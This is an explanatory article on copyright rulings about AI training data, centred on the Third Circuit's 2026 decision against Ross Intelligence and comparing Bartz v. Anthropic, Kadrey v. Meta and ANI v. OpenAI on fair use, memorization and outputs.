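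Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, in 2020. Ross closed its service the next year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. On 29 September 2026, Ross lost its appeal in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that Ross's system, unlike those in most of the pending suits, was not generative AI.

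### A search tool that showed only public text

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Westlaw's editors add *headnotes*, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion, with links to the passages they summarize. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

Writing for a three-judge panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains that a lawyer would type a question in ordinary English, and Ross's program would return relevant passages from about ten million opinions. To train the program, Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers built questions from thousands of Westlaw headnotes, and the "great"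 passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The program therefore learned from the judgement of Westlaw's editors as well as from their wording.

Ross was in a better position on output than any chatbot developer, because its program could only return passages from judicial opinions and no prompt could have made it recite a headnote. But Thomson Reuters sued over the memos used to train the program. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, looked for substantial similarity between the headnotes and those memos, and did not need to examine the program's output. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit quotes his remark that he was "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes" and so could judge the similarity himself.

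Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that were worded differently from the opinions but closely matched the memo questions. Bibas went through them and found that no reasonable juror could deny that 2,243 had been copied. On appeal, Ross no longer disputed the copying or its responsibility for LegalEase's work. It argued instead that copyright did not protect the headnotes and that its use of them was fair.

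The panel rejected the first argument by applying *Feist*, the telephone directory case. Editors had to choose which point of law to summarize, which facts to include and how to phrase the result, and those choices supplied the small amount of creativity that copyright requires. The panel did not decide whether a headnote that copies a judge's words verbatim would qualify, because none of the 2,243 headnotes was a verbatim copy.

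### Why the training was not fair use

American courts weigh four factors when a defendant claims fair use: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is *transformative*, meaning it adds something new or serves a different purpose.

Ross called its use "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, but Ross used them only to train a program. The panel accepted that this intermediate step "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). It still concluded that the use was minimally transformative at best, because Westlaw uses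 headnotes to help researchers find relevant law and Ross used them to build a product that did the same. At the hearing in June, Ross had conceded that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler.

Ross relied on *Authors Guild v. Google*, the case about scanned books, and on software cases such as *Google v. Oracle*. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how the panel distinguished them. Google's book search served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, while Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. In the software cases, programmers had to copy code to reach functional elements that copyright does not protect. Ross could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions but used the headnotes because that was quicker, and the panel answered that "ease is not a justification for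 copying".

The headnotes are published and mostly factual, so their nature slightly favoured Ross. The market factor favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute. Ross's advertising compared its service directly with Westlaw, its prices were "in line with" Westlaw's, and some law firms had switched.

Ross's output contained no headnotes, but this helped it on only one fair use factor, the amount taken, and only in the trial court. Bibas decided that factor in Ross's favour because its users never saw a headnote. The panel asked instead whether Ross had taken more than it needed, and found that it had, since the judicial opinions were freely available. Ross argued that it had used only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the panel replied that each headnote is a complete work. That percentage comes to about 22,000 headnotes, so it presumably covers all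 those in dispute. The 2,243 in Bibas's ruling are about 0.008 per cent.

Good precedent supports Bibas's approach. In the Google case, the New York appeals court looked mainly at how much text the public could see. OpenAI relies on that reasoning in its pending motions in New York, where the Third Circuit's decisions are not binding. The two approaches conflict only when a developer copies a great deal and shows the public very little, which is what most AI developers say they do.

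Displaying copied text does not decide fair use either. The Third Circuit's earlier decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, from April 2026, concerned a website that republished technical standards incorporated into building codes. Sterne Kessler explain that the court found the use transformative despite the verbatim copying, because the site's purpose was to tell people what the law is, and that the standards body had failed to prove market harm. UpCodes was likely to win on fair use even though it showed the public the copied text, and Ross lost even though it did not show its copied text, so purpose and competition explain the two results better than output does.

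### An "ordinary copyright case" and generative AI

Ross presented the appeal as a dispute about the future of AI in law. Montgomery-Reeves answered that it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". A business had used a rival's editorial work without permission to build a replacement for the rival's product. If Ross had given the memos to human researchers as a training manual and sold their answers, the legal analysis would have been much the same.

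She also wrote that the system was not a generative AI because it created no new expression and only returned existing passages. A chatbot developer can therefore argue that the panel never considered models like its own, which produce new text for many purposes unrelated to the books and articles in the training data. This argument uses the generation claim to describe the purpose of the copying, as OpenAI does in New York.

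Before the hearing, Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) listed three differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's AI was not generative, the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross competed more directly with the claimant. Not all of these differences help the developers. A novel has a stronger claim to protection than a headnote, so the nature of the work, which slightly favoured Ross, would count against Meta. Chatbots also compete less directly with novelists than with newspapers, because answering questions about the day's news is closer to what a newspaper sells.

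The panel's remark about ease also creates a problem for some developers. They can argue that a model can't learn modern prose from books whose copyright has expired, so they had to copy recent works. Claimants will reply that the developers could have bought or licensed those books, and that downloading them from a pirate site was merely easier.

Copyright holders welcomed the decision. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a trade group for rights holders, Madigan (2026) expects the reasoning to reach beyond search tools. That is plausible for one part of the reasoning, under which a developer in the Third Circuit can no longer treat "training" as a purpose in itself and has to say what the trained system is for. Copyright lawyers expected parties to test the reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately,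 according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The main criticism comes from Authors Alliance, a non-profit that supports authors who want their work widely available. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the *merger doctrine* and did fair use a disservice. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect an expression when there are only a few ways to express the idea, since protecting the words would in effect protect the idea. There are few accurate ways to state a rule of law in 800 characters, the length Westlaw's editors aim for. The objection is weaker for the 2,243 headnotes than for headnotes in general, because the opinions stated the same points in noticeably different words. Even so, millions of narrow copyrights in summaries of the law make it riskier for anyone else to summarize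 it.

Ross sought more time to ask the full court to rehear the case, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). Ross argued in its petition that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The appeal concerned only originality and fair use, so the rest of the lawsuit is still before the trial court.

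### Bartz and Kadrey

Fifteen months before the Ross decision, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that training language models on books was fair use. The authors who sued did not claim in either case that the model had given anyone an infringing copy.

Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June 2025. He found the training highly transformative because Anthropic had used the books to build a system that writes new text, not to replace the books. He assumed the authors were right that the trained models retained compressed copies of their works. Because Anthropic's filters kept those copies from users, the storage question that divided the London and Munich courts made no difference to his ruling. He compared the filters to the limits Google had placed on snippets. If users had seen infringing outputs, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case", and they remained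 free to bring one if that happened.

Alsup treated each act of copying as a separate use. He held that it was fair use for Anthropic to buy millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages, but not to download more than seven million pirated books and keep them in a permanent library. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies, although the case involved no infringing output.

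Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* on narrower grounds. He agreed that training is highly transformative but gave most weight to its effect on the market, and he described three ways authors might show harm. A model might reproduce their books, letting people read them without paying. Developers might train on the books without paying for licences. Or the model might flood the market with competing works, which readers would buy instead.

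Chhabria rejected the argument about lost licence income as circular, because an author can claim that income only if the law already requires a licence. Bibas had taken the opposite view in the Ross case a few months earlier, when he counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. Chhabria thought the argument about competing works could often succeed, and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. But the authors had barely made that argument and had no evidence for it. His ruling bound only the thirteen authors before him, and he stressed that it did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

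Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the Llama models regurgitate their training data and never obtained more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Chhabria concluded that Llama could not generate "enough text from the plaintiffs' books to matter". In his view, the analysis would change if a model did reproduce whole books, because it would look more like a means of repackaging them than a new tool and would harm their sales in the most direct way.

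Extraction experiments by Cooper and colleagues complicate that record. They found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the thirteen authors. This is consistent with the ceiling of 50 words, because each passage the researchers extracted was only about 37 words long, but together the passages cover most of the book. A limit on the longest quotation is therefore weak evidence of how much of the text a model retains.

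The market finding would probably hold despite this evidence, because nobody would type in half of Coates's book to get the other half instead of buying a copy. *Harry Potter*, which the researchers recovered from six tokens with a short program, would be a much harder case for Meta, but its author was not among the plaintiffs.

### ANI v. OpenAI in Delhi

Courts outside the United States face a further complication because the training usually took place elsewhere. ANI, one of India's largest news agencies, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court over both the training and ChatGPT's answers. Justice Amit Bansal refused an interim injunction in July 2026. His findings are *prima facie*, meaning they rest on a first look at the evidence and may change at trial.

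Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models in the United States. *Llama in India*, a commentary on legal scholar Andrés Guadamuz's blog TechnoLlama, reports that Bansal accepted jurisdiction because ANI's main place of business is in India. He also accepted that the Indian copyright statute has no force abroad. But he considered the training and the allegedly infringing outputs parts of a single chain of events, so the statute could apply to the output phase. He then assessed the training under Indian law too.

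Guadamuz praises most of the order but calls this part dubious. He argues that training and output are separate acts and that merging them does exactly what the territorial limit should prevent. The facts of the case support his objection. Only an output in India could have linked the training to India, and Bansal found no output that reproduced a substantial part of ANI's articles, so the remaining copying took place in another country.

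The judge's approach does address a real difficulty, which also led Getty to argue that importing a model trained abroad was an infringement. If a national court can never consider foreign training, a developer can avoid the strictest laws by choosing where to train. Other courts have found ways to consider foreign training without merging the two acts. The Munich judges, for example, applied American law to Suno's training in the United States.

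ANI's examples of output came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI showed that these models could not have memorized the articles, because their training had ended before ANI published them, mostly in August and September 2024. ChatGPT had found the material on the web when asked, and its answers summarized the news without copying ANI's prose, even after ANI told it to reproduce text "exactly". Bansal left the legal status of such retrieval for trial because ANI had not raised it.

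OpenAI did not deny that it had copied ANI's works for training. India has no exception for text and data mining, so Bansal relied on the exception for fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research". He thought OpenAI's commercial purpose did not rule out this exception, provided that the company had not taken the articles from pirate collections or bypassed paywalls. He considered the use private because the copies never reached the public, and fair because ANI and OpenAI were in different businesses and chatbots benefit society.

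"Private" is a strained description of the work of one of the world's largest AI companies, and Bansal's reasoning depends heavily on the lack of outputs that reproduce ANI's articles. ANI had shown only that ChatGPT did not recite articles it had never trained on. If at trial ANI tests articles from before the models' training ended and ChatGPT reproduces some verbatim, the copies will have reached the public, and Bansal's grounds for calling the use private and limited to training will be much weaker.

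### Where output matters to a training claim

In all four cases the defendant had copied protected works for training, and no court found an infringing output.

| Case | What users received | Ruling on the training | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Passages from public court opinions | Not fair use | Ross built a substitute for Westlaw |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | No infringing output alleged | Fair use, but not the pirated library | The model writes new text |
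| *Kadrey v. Meta* | At most 50 words of any book in tests | Fair use on this record | No evidence of market harm |
| *ANI v. OpenAI* | Summaries of articles newer than the models | Permitted, provisionally | Private use for research, no competition |

None of the outputs infringed, so they cannot explain why the rulings differ. Non-infringing output defeats a claim over output, but a claim over training concerns copies the developer made while assembling the data and running the training, before the model predicted anything for a user. A developer cannot answer that claim by arguing that the finished model generates its text, holds no copy or merely responds to prompts. Ross could make a stronger argument, that its program could not show anyone a headnote, and it still lost.

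Output becomes relevant once the developer pleads an exception. A developer that says it copied books to learn patterns of language has a weaker argument if its model recites them, and the recited text may also replace sales of the books. Output that doesn't reproduce the training material helps a defendant but is not sufficient. Ross lost because its product competed with Westlaw, even though the product's output did not reproduce any of Westlaw's material.

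Courts have not settled how much an infringing output should affect the ruling on training. If it counts fully, fairness may vary from book to book. A judge could find that Meta's copying of *Harry Potter* was unfair and its copying of *Sandman Slim* was fair, although Meta treated both files the same way. Alsup's approach avoids this by judging training by its general purpose and leaving any recited passage to a separate claim. Authors whose books a model reproduces can then still sue over the output. Authors whose books were used in training but never appear in the output can sue only over the training, and that claim will usually depend on proof of competition that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs did not supply.
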